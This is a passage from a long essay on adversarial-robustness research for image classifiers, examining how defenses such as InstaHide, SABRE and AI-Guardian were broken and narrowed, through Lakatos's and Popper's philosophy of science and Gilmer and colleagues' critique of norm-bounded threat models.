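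The replies about fewer encodings and federated learning are specific enough to test, but the one about federated learning abandons a use that the InstaHide paper had advertised. The paper suggested that participants with little computing power could encode their images and send them to a central server, which would do the rest of the work. That server would receive the same kind of data that the challenge gave to attackers. The paper said that this use depended on the level of security needed, but it didn't say what level InstaHide provides.

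### Whether there was a claim to refute

Carlini's main complaint is that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy. A usual definition states what an attacker cannot learn and under what conditions. Differential privacy, for instance, requires that nobody can tell from the output whether a particular person's data went into it. Without a definition, the attackers had to propose their own and show that InstaHide failed to meet them, and its authors could always reply that they had meant something else. Carlini regards the remark about RSA as such a reply. He exempts the challenge, which set a definite task that an attacker could complete.

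This is mostly fair, but Carlini overstates it when he says that the paper made no refutable claims. Its abstract states that "successfully attacking privacy requires attackers to solve a difficult computational problem", and the attack contradicted that, at least for 100 images. As Carlini explains, the theorem behind the statement proves that some specially constructed images are hard to recover, not that ordinary photographs are. His description better fits the paper's claim that *known* methods of recovering an image take a great deal of computation, because a new method can't refute a claim about the methods known at the time.

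Carlini also misstates InstaHide's aim, describing it as a way to publish a trained model without leaking the training data. InstaHide is meant to hide images from anyone who watches the training, and the paper criticizes differential privacy because it protects only the finished model. The error doesn't affect Carlini's attack, which works on the encodings, but he would have been less likely to make it if the InstaHide paper had set out a threat model in the usual form.

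The authors were more open about the attack than he first suggested. His post criticizes them for not withdrawing InstaHide from the Bell Labs Prize, where it took second place in December 2020. He later added that they had told the prize committee about the attack and posted his solution on the leaderboard. In a footnote to the current version of the paper, they write that the attack suggests the security analysis "may need some revisions". This partly withdraws the security claim, but the abstract still contains the sentence about a difficult computational problem.

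### Later tests of InstaHide

In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) added data augmentation, which InstaHide's designers had not relied on in their replies. This common practice randomly alters training images, for instance by cropping or mirroring them. They found that it easily defeated Carlini's attack, presumably because different encodings of one image no longer line up pixel by pixel, so averaging them produces a blur.

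A defender could have announced the repaired scheme at this point, with an experiment to support it. Luo and colleagues instead designed an attack for the repaired version. One network picks out encodings that probably come from the same private image, and another fuses them into a single picture while allowing for the augmentation. The attack recovered the private images, which showed that the repair had stopped one method of attack without making the images hard to recover. Only a new attack could have shown this.

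The claim about federated learning fared better. Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who include all four of InstaHide's authors, noted in 2021 that neither side had tested the scheme in that setting. Gradients are not safe in themselves. An attacker who sees the gradient g* that a private image produced can start from a guess x, calculate the gradient g(x) that the guess would produce, and adjust the guess to minimize

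1 − cos(g(x), g*) + α·TV(x)

The first two terms are smallest when the two gradients point in the same direction. TV(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and the weight α sets how strongly the attack favours smooth images. Against InstaHide, even a perfect attack would recover only an encoded image, which the attacker would still have to decode.

They found that the leading attack of this kind relied on information an attacker might not have, namely the private images' labels and certain averages the network computes from those images during training. Without the averages, the attack lost some of the detail in a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images and couldn't produce a recognizable version of a single ImageNet photograph.

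When Huang and colleagues tested the defenses, they gave the attacker both advantages back. They concluded that a suitable combination of defenses still made the attack less effective, and that the best attacks then known could be resisted with a small loss of accuracy. Giving the attacker more than the claim requires is a good way to test it, and better than anything in the replies of 2020. The result is still limited, because they were testing their own claim and used the attacks known in 2021. Their conclusion is also about combinations of defenses, so it doesn't establish that InstaHide is enough by itself.

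### The repairs to SABRE

The defenders changed SABRE after Carlini's first break but kept its claim. Their corrected code contained a component missing from the paper. They told Carlini that they had left such details out for lack of space and that the details were not fundamental to the method.

The code that Carlini prints makes this hard to accept. The new component rounds pixel values to a number of decimal places that depends on ε. At an ε of 8/255, it keeps one decimal place. At 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST, it keeps none, so each pixel becomes fully black or fully white. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. Rounding also cancels any change of up to 0.3 to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, as most pixels in an MNIST digit do. On MNIST, the supposed detail could therefore provide much of the defense by itself.

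Rounding also hides the gradient, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. An attacker therefore needs the approximation that SABRE's first evaluation had wrongly applied to the filter, but the second evaluation left it out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the new version.

The authors then said this fix was incomplete and needed adjusting for CIFAR-10. Over the next six weeks, Carlini wrote to them six times for the code or a description, and asked the conference's program chairs for help. He received neither, and published his account on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. The code arrived later that month, with changes to about 300 lines that the paper again didn't cover, and Carlini broke it by disabling a single line.

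Correcting faulty code is reasonable, and the authors did eventually provide something to test. But for those six weeks they claimed to have a working defense that nobody outside the team could try to attack. Each repair also made more work for Carlini, while the published paper, which described none of the new components, stayed on the program.

Fort gave a milder form of the same response when he pointed to a stronger version of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. He reported that version's accuracy under a stated norm and bound, so an attacker with access to the model could check it. The figure isn't evidence that the version his critics attacked is robust.

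### AI-Guardian and the missing scores

Carlini reports that his attack cut AI-Guardian's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8% under the original paper's threat model. The attack produced the particular label he wanted on 92% of images. The 8% is presumably the remaining images, which would explain why it differs from the 0% accuracy given earlier.

AI-Guardian's authors had argued that an attacker would need to hack into the server to learn the secret pattern it stamps on each image. Carlini got it by sending the server ordinary queries and reading the scores it returned for each class:

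1. He submitted an all-black image, and then 784 images that each had one pixel lit. If lighting a pixel left the scores unchanged, the secret pattern covered that pixel.
2. He worked out how the defense shuffles its labels from the unprotected base model, by measuring how easily he could push images of each class into every other class. The shuffled pairs were the easiest.
3. He adjusted a guess at the pattern until the base model, given images stamped with the guess, produced the same scores as the defended model.

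He tested each step on 100 models with different secrets, and recovered every secret exactly. AI-Guardian's authors acknowledged that the attack fools their defense.

A defender might still point out that many services return only a label, so a real attacker may not have the scores. This would be a new limit, because the threat model, as Carlini describes it, lets the attacker see them. Someone could test whether the defense holds under that limit. Lighting one pixel would hardly ever change the label, so finding the covered pixels would take more queries and a cleverer method. Matching the pattern would also be harder, but working out the label shuffle would not, since that step requires no queries to the defended model.

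Carlini gives some evidence against this narrower claim in an appendix, where he mentions another attack that makes no queries to the defended model. He says it worked well, but he left it out of the main paper because it worked less well than the one he published. Without figures, we can't tell how much robustness AI-Guardian would keep against this attack, but withholding scores wouldn't hinder it, since it makes no queries.

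### When a narrower claim is worth having

Narrowing a claim is not always an evasion. Narrowing a false claim until it is true makes it more useful, because people can then act on it safely. A hospital that believed InstaHide's encodings were safe to hand over might have sent its patients' scans to a server that could decode them. If it knows that the evidence covers only gradients, and only the attacks of 2021, it can keep the encodings to itself and watch for new attacks. Critics who ridicule every narrowing also give defenders a reason to keep defending the original claim.

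Carlini would rather see a broken scheme abandoned. He points to cryptography, where designers began work on replacements for DES and for the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 as soon as these showed any weakness. That standard is easier to meet when a good replacement is available. InstaHide's designers argued that the alternatives were much worse for their purpose, because meaningful differential privacy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20% and cryptographic methods were too slow for large networks. In that situation, weak protection can be better than none, as long as its users know how weak it is.

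A narrow claim can also be true but useless. If a defense withstands only attackers who see 10 encodings of each image, and every real deployment reveals 50, the defense protects nobody. The defender should therefore explain who is actually in the narrower situation. InstaHide had an answer for federated learning, which was already a common way to train a model on data from several owners.

A defender can narrow a claim in one sentence, but an attacker may need weeks to test the new version, and by then the defender may have narrowed it again. It seems fair to expect defenders to attack the narrower claim themselves first, with at least the knowledge and access that its threat model grants. The InstaHide team tested its narrower claim this way in 2021, some months after first relying on it.

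## Lakatos's protective belt applied to adversarial defenses

Philosophers of science have long argued about what a failed prediction refutes. In 1905, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a theory by itself. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs Newton's laws (T), but also the planet's mass and past positions, a theory of how the telescope works, and the assumption that no unknown body is pulling on the planet (A₁ to Aₙ). If the planet turns up somewhere else, the astronomer can reason only this far:

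If T, A₁, …, and Aₙ are all true, the planet will be at O. The planet is not at O, so at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

At least one assumption on the list is wrong, but the astronomer doesn't know which, and can keep Newton's laws by giving up one of the other assumptions.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed how long a theory can be protected from failed predictions in his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He imagines a physicist who finds a small planet straying from the path calculated with Newton's theory. The physicist blames an unseen second planet, and astronomers spend three years building a telescope to look for it. When they find nothing, he blames a cloud of dust for hiding the planet. When a satellite fails to find the cloud, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing its instruments. He never has to give up Newton's theory,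 although any of these searches could have led to a famous discovery.

Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos tried to improve on, accepted that anyone can rescue a theory like this. He objected to "conventionalist stratagems", rescues that only add an assumption to fit the awkward result or quietly change what the theory's terms mean. To prevent them, he wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. A threat model is such an agreement, and a reader who checks whether a defender published a limit before or after the break is applying Popper's rule.

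Lakatos thought that applying the rule strictly would mean rejecting much of the best science. Astronomers knew for 85 years that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory before they treated the mismatch as a refutation, and he thought they were right to wait. He wanted a standard that would allow this patience without excusing every rescue of a theory.

### The hard core and the belt

Lakatos judges a whole series of theories, which he calls a research programme. Its hard core is a set of assumptions that its supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Other assumptions, such as the number of planets, their shapes, and the way the atmosphere bends light, form a protective belt around the core. When a prediction fails, the supporters change assumptions in the belt.

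Newton used the observations of the astronomer John Flamsteed. When they disagreed with his theory, Newton gave Flamsteed a better account of how the atmosphere refracts light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures.

A programme also includes a plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet and a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size and spin, and finally let them pull on each other. He knew each early version was false and knew roughly what would replace it, so he learned little when one failed to match observation.

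Lakatos's test applies to the changes between successive versions of a theory, where each version deals with some failure of the one before and keeps whatever that one got right. The series is progressive if each version also predicts something new and unexpected, and some of these predictions come true from time to time. Otherwise it is degenerating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives his favourite examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did. Marxists predicted that workers would become poorer, and when living standards rose instead, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. Lakatos objected that they devised such explanations only after the event.

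Lakatos first counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the fact. His colleague Elie Zahar later persuaded him to count known facts too, if the theory was not designed to explain them. Mercury's orbit could then count as a new prediction of Einstein's theory, even though astronomers had known about it for nearly a century, because Einstein had built the theory to solve other problems.

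Zahar's amendment suits adversarial defenses well. If a defender adjusts a model until it withstands three known attacks, its success against those three is no surprise, so success against a fourth attack that someone else invents a year later is much better evidence for the defense.

### Where a defense keeps its belt

Lakatos wrote about physics, chemistry and mathematics, so applying his terms to adversarial defenses is an interpretation. In the most natural reading, the hard core is the belief that some approach, such as adversarial training, can make models secure. The protective belt is the set of choices a defender makes to test that belief, including the norm, the value of ε, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the code.

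A fully specified robustness claim has almost no protective belt, so its defender can't escape every break the way the physicist in the story escaped every failed search. One such claim is that, for a particular network and a test image x with label y, no change of at most 0.3 per pixel makes the network give a wrong answer. If an attacker responds with an altered image, the defender can still question whether it meets the five conditions for an in-scope break. Anyone with the two images and the weights can check most of these conditions in a few minutes, and a few people can check the label by looking. If all five conditions hold, only the claim itself can be wrong.

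A prediction of a planet's orbit from Newton's theory holds only if no unknown influence is disturbing the planet, and nobody can observe that there is none. The physicist's list of assumptions is therefore open-ended. A threat model closes the list, because the defense's claim covers every permitted change, whatever its cause.

The dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows how quickly a defender can exhaust a closed list of objections. Fort correctly blamed the attack code, much as Newton had blamed Flamsteed's data. Once the attackers had fixed the code and still broken the defense, he could not blame the size of the perturbation again. He could still argue that the attack had changed some of the labels or had targeted a weaker version of the model, but others can test both claims.

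A claim about one network and one set of digits is easy to refute, but that would not have impressed Lakatos. He remarks that "all swans are white" is also easy to refute if it merely describes swans, and is then a mere curiosity. It becomes scientifically interesting if it means that being a swan causes whiteness, but then a black swan might only show that another cause was also at work. The claim about the network is likewise a curiosity if taken alone. People care about it because they hope it supports a broader claim, that the model will be safe to use when someone is trying to fool it.

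Most of the belt lies between these two claims. To get from the first to the second, a defender has to assume that

- real attackers will make only changes of the declared kind and size;
- they will know no more than the threat model grants them; and
- the model in use will run the same code as the one in the tests.

Suppose a company installs an L∞-trained image classifier, and someone fools it by tilting a picture. The claim that the classifier is robust within an L∞ ball is still true, since a tilt usually changes the pixels by far more than the ball allows. The defender can therefore blame the choice of norm and continue to believe in adversarial training. A critic would be right that the system failed, but the defender would also be right that nobody refuted the paper.

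Lakatos's test can be applied to how a defender responds to a break. When Engstrom and colleagues retrained networks on rotated and shifted images, the networks did well against a more thorough search for adversarial rotations and shifts than the one used in training. This was a modest but real success. A defender who merely adds "except for rotations" to the original claim makes no new prediction.

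Lakatos's standard gives a fairly exact reason to distrust narrowing a threat model. At a given level of robust accuracy, a claim about changes of up to ε = 0.3 rules out everything that a claim about changes of up to ε = 0.2 does, and more. Reducing ε therefore always reduces what the claim predicts. Lakatos allows a new version of the claim to drop the part that the break refuted, but requires it to add a new prediction. A defender who retreats from white-box attackers to attackers who see only the model's labels could predict how many queries such an attacker would need. An attack that succeeded with a tenth as many would refute the new claim.

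### Three ways to answer a counterexample

Lakatos had earlier studied how mathematicians rescue theorems, and a footnote in the 1970 essay connects those rescues with Popper's stratagems. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents the history as a classroom dialogue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class has noticed that the number of corners (V) minus edges (E) plus faces (F) always seems to equal 2. The teacher offers a proof by the French mathematician Cauchy, which starts by treating the solid as a hollow shell of thin rubber. After removing one face, you can stretch the rest flat on the blackboard, where the remaining steps are easier.

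The students then find solids that don't fit. The table gives several of their examples, a cube for comparison, and two solids discussed below.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
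| Cube with a square hole drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

A student called Delta responds by monster-barring, which means redefining the terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. He says the cube with a cavity isn't a polyhedron because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. When shown the joined tetrahedra, he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Another student, Alpha, asks whether Delta dares to claim that he always meant a surface, and suggests that he simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem safe forever and leave nothing to investigate.

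The late remark that InstaHide was never meant to match RSA came close to this. It may well have been sincere, as Delta may have been, but nobody could check. The objection that an attack changed an image's true label also removes a counterexample, but it is different because the label y was part of the claim from the start. A defender who makes this objection can lose the argument if people still read the image as y.

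The teacher responds to Delta by asking for a counterexample that satisfies all of the definitions, instead of arguing about which one is right, and Alpha produces the picture frame. Attackers can do the same. If a defender might later say that the real limit was 4/255 instead of 8/255, an attack that works at 4/255 breaks the defense under either limit.

Exception-barring is more honest. In the second part of *Proofs and Refutations*, a student called Beta admits that the theorem was false, lists the exceptions, and says it holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or multiple structure. The teacher asks how he knows that the list is complete. Lakatos notes that the mathematician Lhuilier had published such a list and believed it was complete, but he had missed the joined tetrahedra, which another mathematician noticed twenty years later. The list can also exclude too much, since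 the drilled cube has a tunnel but still satisfies the formula.

Beta then narrows his claim to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes, for which he considers the theorem safe. The teacher objects that some convex polyhedra might still be exceptions, and that the theorem may hold for many of the polyhedra Beta has excluded.

Limiting a claim to an lp-ball is a similar retreat, from images that look alike to a region that researchers could define. Both of the teacher's worries apply to it. The ball still contains exceptions, since some changes within the usual MNIST bound alter the label people give. It also excludes good cases, since L∞ training gave some protection against the other kinds of attack that Kang and colleagues tried, which a claim limited to the L∞ ball doesn't cover.

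The teacher's own method is lemma-incorporation. He asks which step of the proof the counterexample violates, and makes that step a condition of the theorem. Gregory Currie, a philosopher who has written on Lakatos, puts it in logical notation. The original conjecture has the form

for every x, if P(x) then Q(x)

where P(x) means that x is a polyhedron, and Q(x) means that V − E + F = 2 for x. The improved theorem replaces P(x) with P′(x), which states the conditions that the proof actually uses. One of these is that you can stretch the solid flat after removing a face. This excludes the cube with a cavity and the picture frame, and it explains why they fail. It also keeps the L-shaped block, which isn't convex but stretches flat without trouble, so Beta had given it up for nothing.

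The nearest match among defenses is the repair that would answer the floating-point attack on certified networks. The attack showed that the proof assumed, without stating it, that the computer calculates the network's output exactly. A defender who replaces this assumption with a bound on the rounding error has learned from the counterexample where the proof went wrong.

Defenders without a proof can't use this method, because they have no list of steps to inspect. This may be one reason they so often list exceptions instead. They can do something similar if they find out why an attack worked. For example, the threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found in the MNIST network lets defenders predict that other attacks that make large changes to a few pixels will also work, which they couldn't predict from a list of exceptions alone.

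### Adversarial training and hidden gradients

Two groups of defenses have had very different histories, and the comparison is probably the best use of Lakatos's test in this field.

Mądry and colleagues published their method of adversarial training in 2017 and made a risky prediction with it. They argued that projected gradient descent is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients, so a network trained to withstand it should also withstand gradient attacks that nobody had yet invented. They also found that this training worked better on larger networks, which suggested a direction for later work.

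The prediction has held up fairly well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested the method in 2018 and did not overturn its claims. Later attacks have lowered the scores of adversarially trained networks, but usually by a few points and not to zero. Meanwhile the scores themselves have risen. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ bound of 8/255, the progress looks like this:

| Network | Accuracy under attack |
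|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | about 46% |
| Top entry that Croce and colleagues show on RobustBench | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% |

The 2017 figure comes from the team's own attack, and the others come from AutoAttack or a slightly stronger attack, so the improvement is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

The other group consists of defenses that hide their gradients. A defense can include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient differs each time, or pass the image through such a long calculation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Gradient-based attacks such as projected gradient descent then fail, and the model looks robust even if there are many adversarial examples near the image.

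*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven hid their gradients in one of these ways, often without their designers intending it. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The attacker replaces a step that has no gradient with a similar step that has one, averages the gradient over many random draws if the defense uses randomness, and handles the long calculation by rewriting the problem in different variables.

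These defenses failed Lakatos's test because their claims kept turning out false, not because they predicted too little. Most of them made bold claims, often of higher accuracy than adversarial training could offer. Each new design blocked existing attacks, and then a modified attack got through. This happened to defensive distillation in 2016 and to the seven defenses in 2018, and SABRE still had a version of the problem in 2024.

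The attackers' account did much better, and if any programme besides adversarial training was progressive, it was theirs. According to Lakatos, a theory is refuted only when a rival explains everything the old theory got right, predicts something more, and has some of those extra predictions confirmed. The attackers could explain why the defenses had seemed to work, since gradient-based attacks fail when they have no gradient to follow. They also predicted that adversarial examples still existed and that a repaired attack would find them, and they were right in nearly every case.

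The contrast is only partial. The adversarially trained MNIST network's declared L∞ claim held up, but the network's threshold also hides gradients.

The rising scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Lakatos says that a new fact counts as progress only if it was unlikely given what you knew before, so finding a second white swan after the first is no progress. Once people had seen that larger networks and more data improved robust accuracy, a higher score from a still larger network was not very surprising. It may be valuable engineering, but the claims' survival against attacks their designers had not seen is more telling in Lakatos's terms. Bartoldson and colleagues did make a prediction that could fail when they extrapolated from their results that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. A network that scored well above this on the same images would show that they were wrong.

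### Problems with the comparison

A single defense is too small to be a research programme in Lakatos's sense. His examples lasted for decades and involved many people, while a typical defense consists of one paper, one break and perhaps one repair. SABRE went through several versions, but only over months, and Newton's programme would also have looked bad if judged on its first three drafts. It therefore seems wrong to call an individual defense degenerating. A critic can instead say that its claim is false, which is clearer and easier to establish.

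This objection also affects the comparison above. Adversarial training is a reasonable candidate for a programme, since researchers have knowingly built on one another's work for years and share a central idea. The gradient-hiding defenses have little in common except the flaw that attackers found in them. Their designers had different ideas about why their methods should work, and many would have denied that they were hiding gradients. Lakatos required some continuity between the members of a series, partly because otherwise anyone could make a series look progressive by adding an unrelated prediction that happens to be true. By that standard, the gradient-hiding defenses are a list of similar failures, not a programme. Those failures are still a good reason to be suspicious of the next defense that hides gradients, but they don't show that a shared hard core was wrong.

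More generally, nobody can tell in advance which programmes will recover. If the earth moves around the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus. Lakatos's followers have also made embarrassing misjudgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Urbach argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that attempts to explain group differences in IQ by environment were a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence of large IQ gains between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

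The philosopher Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma for Lakatos. If the test requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, it will end some that would have recovered. If it allows them to carry on, it is hard to see how it differs from having no rules. Lakatos answered that he was only appraising programmes, not advising anyone, and that scientists could stay with a degenerating one as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. The encyclopedia suggests that he never had a full answer.

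The dilemma is less serious for defenses than it was for physics, because different people have different decisions to make. A researcher who still believes in filtering noise out of images can reasonably spend another five years on it, and might turn out to be right. A hospital choosing software this year needs to know whether the current version does what its makers say, which it can learn from a test of a specified claim without judging the future of the approach. A defender can also meet Lakatos's demand for honesty while keeping the core, by writing on the first page that every version so far has failed.

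Lakatos's test applies to the claims made about a defense, such as "This network keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255", which can be shown to be false. It doesn't measure whether the defense succeeds as engineering. A defense can be useful without a true theory behind it, even if some attackers can break it. It can also live up to its claim and still be useless because it is too slow or loses too much accuracy on ordinary images.

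Attackers look for whatever a defense has overlooked, whereas planets move the same way whatever Newton's theory predicts. This makes surviving an attack more impressive than passing an ordinary test, provided that the attackers were competent and tried hard. But it also makes past success a less reliable guide to future success. If a defense becomes popular, more people will have a reason to break it, and they may not limit themselves to the kinds of input changes that researchers have been measuring.

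Lakatos's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap could also apply to research on adversarial defenses. Carnap set out to explain how evidence supports scientific theories. Each attempt raised technical problems, which he handled with great skill, and he ended up writing about the chances of drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought Carnap was solving problems of his own making and had lost sight of the original one. Researchers adopted the lp-ball as a simple first case on the way to secure systems, much as Newton began with a single planet before adding the others. If researchers mostly keep raising the leaderboard score at 8/255, adversarial training could be progressive by that score and still make little progress on security.

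## Whether norm-bounded robustness measures security

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on small perturbations had already lost touch with security. Many of the defense papers they surveyed described small perturbations as a serious danger to deployed systems. But they knew of no work under the usual rules that had analysed who might attack a real system and then tried to protect it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

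1. A researcher who claims that a defense improves security should be able to describe a plausible attacker, including what that attacker wants and can do.
2. Few plausible attackers have to keep their changes too small for people to notice.
3. Many have an easier way to get what they want, sometimes without fooling the model at all.
4. Researchers nearly always test defenses against small changes to images drawn at random from a dataset.

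A defense can therefore do well in these tests without making any real system safer. This conclusion applies only to papers that claim to improve security, since someone who studies small perturbations to learn how neural networks work doesn't need to assume an attacker.

### What attackers are free to do

To support the claim that few attackers need subtlety, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

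| Kind of action | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Starts from a given input, and nobody may be able to detect the change | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Starts from a given input, and must keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that looks real to a person | Disguising a banned person's face to get past a camera while guards watch |
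| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries a certain payload | Sending spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

How visible an attacker's change can be depends largely on who sees it. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or one filmed from a television screen. Pirates have even hidden films inside 360-degree videos. The guards in the disguise example want to stop the attacker, but they have never seen the undisguised face, so the disguise only has to look like somebody's real face.

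Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where it made sense to limit the attacker to indistinguishable changes. They found none, though they allowed that one might turn up later. In many of their examples, a subtle change would help the attacker deny the attack more easily or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different image.

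### Easier ways to attack

Papers on defenses often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and both work from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars already need to handle missing ones.

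The other examples fail for different reasons. A driver could make a number plate that looks normal to people but that traffic cameras misread. The misreading would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, while a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewer too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than people do, but the bank would reverse the payment as soon as a teller looked at the cheque. An ordinary forgery might go undetected for longer. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance has to fool the guard as well as the camera, so they would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses that fool only the camera.

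The stop sign example also gives some support for studying changes that people overlook. A missing sign endangers human drivers too, so somebody will probably report it. An attacker who wanted to make only self-driving cars crash, and to keep doing so for months, would have a good reason to choose a change that people don't notice. This attacker may be unlikely, but a researcher could describe one in a paragraph, and most of the papers gave less description than that.

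### When a defense is worth its cost

Most strong defenses lower accuracy on ordinary images, so their value depends on how often attacks happen. A defense against unlikely attacks might still be worth having if it had no drawbacks.

Suppose that attackers supply a share q of all inputs. Compared with an undefended model, the defense loses c percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains r points on attacked ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall if

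qr > (1 − q)c, which is the same as q > c/(c + r)

Goodfellow (2018) in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* and the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which he co-wrote, apply this reasoning to adversarial logit pairing (ALP). ALP is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for giving different scores to an image and its attacked copy. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that ALP raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack from 0.7% to 27.9%, so r is 27.2. Goodfellow gives the break-even share as 7.1%, which implies c is about 2.08.

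If 710 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, ALP gets about 193 more of the attacked inputs right (27.2% of 710) and about 193 more of the clean ones wrong (2.08% of 9,290).

The same comparison also rules out ordinary adversarial training, which reached only 3.9% accuracy under attack in the version Kannan and colleagues used. In Goodfellow's plot, either ALP or the undefended network does better at every attack rate. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only 3.2 points, so it would have been the best choice at some attack rate only if it had lowered accuracy on clean images by less than about a quarter of a point.

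The 7.1% depends on several assumptions, and changing one of them can change it substantially. Only the first figure in the table below comes from the sources. The others are the formula's results under invented but possible conditions.

| Assumption | Share of inputs that must be attacks |
|---|---|
| ALP as reported | 7.1% |
| A mistake on an attacked input does ten times the harm | 0.8% |
| ALP's true accuracy under attack is 5% | 33% |
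| Only one attack in ten stays within the bound, and ALP has no effect on the rest | 43% |

The harm from a mistake varies widely between systems. A bank may lose far more from one forged cheque than from ten honest ones that its machine can't read, so it could reasonably install a defense against rare attacks. The 5% figure is hypothetical, but Kannan and colleagues used attacks of at most ten steps, and longer attacks have broken other defenses. Goodfellow warns that a smarter attack could change the result. He also notes that the calculation treats the attack rate as fixed, although attackers may prefer weaker models. The calculation would therefore undervalue a defense that drove attackers elsewhere.

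The last row connects the calculation to the argument about real attackers. If most of them make visible changes or knock over the sign, a defense against small perturbations is worthwhile only if its benefit against the few who do neither outweighs its drawbacks.

### Ordinary mistakes as a way in

Lower accuracy on clean images can also help an attacker directly. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets an image wrong. If a defense causes more mistakes, an attacker who can keep trying will find one sooner. For instance, the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues tested misclassified more than twice as many clean images as their ordinary network. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that we should assume a defense makes a system less secure if it increases test error.

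Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this, and the paper includes his dissent. He thinks the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, whether it works repeatedly, and whether it fools other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original. These images are a negligible part of all possible inputs, but they fool most undefended models, and an attacker knows exactly how to make them.

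Which view is right depends on whether the attacker can choose the starting input. Someone trying to get one particular photograph past a filter can't use a different photograph that the filter happens to misread, so security depends on how the model handles images close to that photograph. A spammer can rewrite a message from scratch, and so can use any mistake that lets an advertisement through.

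### If attackers can make small changes too

Defenders of norm-bounded testing can reply that an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. If the attacker can submit every input in the norm ball where researchers tested the model, the attacker can use any failure in that ball. A model with almost no accuracy at 8/255 is therefore insecure against anyone who can upload an image file and would gain from a wrong label.

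This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses attacks within the ball as artificial, but it doesn't help someone who wants to argue for a defense. Perfect accuracy throughout B would not show how the defense performs on the rest of A, which is usually much larger than B.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its declared bound. They left every bright pixel and its close neighbours unchanged and altered the background without restriction. The digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew lines across the image at random angles, which required no knowledge of the network and caused a mistake within six attempts half the time.

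Sometimes the norm ball contains inputs that an attacker can't produce. A person who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't control the exact pixel values that a car's camera will record. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems. The features these systems measure depend on one another, so many small changes to the feature values would describe traffic that nobody could send. For such a system, a failure inside the ball is evidence of insecurity only if someone can produce real traffic that causes it.

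Gilmer and colleagues also write that without certainty about what attackers can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". This seems too strong. If a model withstands small changes to its input, an attacker who relied on such changes will have to find another method.

### Whether it is a useful first problem

Another reply is that the lp-ball was never meant to describe real attackers. Goodfellow, who helped introduce the test in 2014, calls it a toy game and compares it to the fruit flies that geneticists study for convenience. Researchers would like to test a model on every possible image, but nobody can label them all. An image very close to a labelled one probably has the same label, so researchers can test the model on new images from the ball without labelling them by hand.

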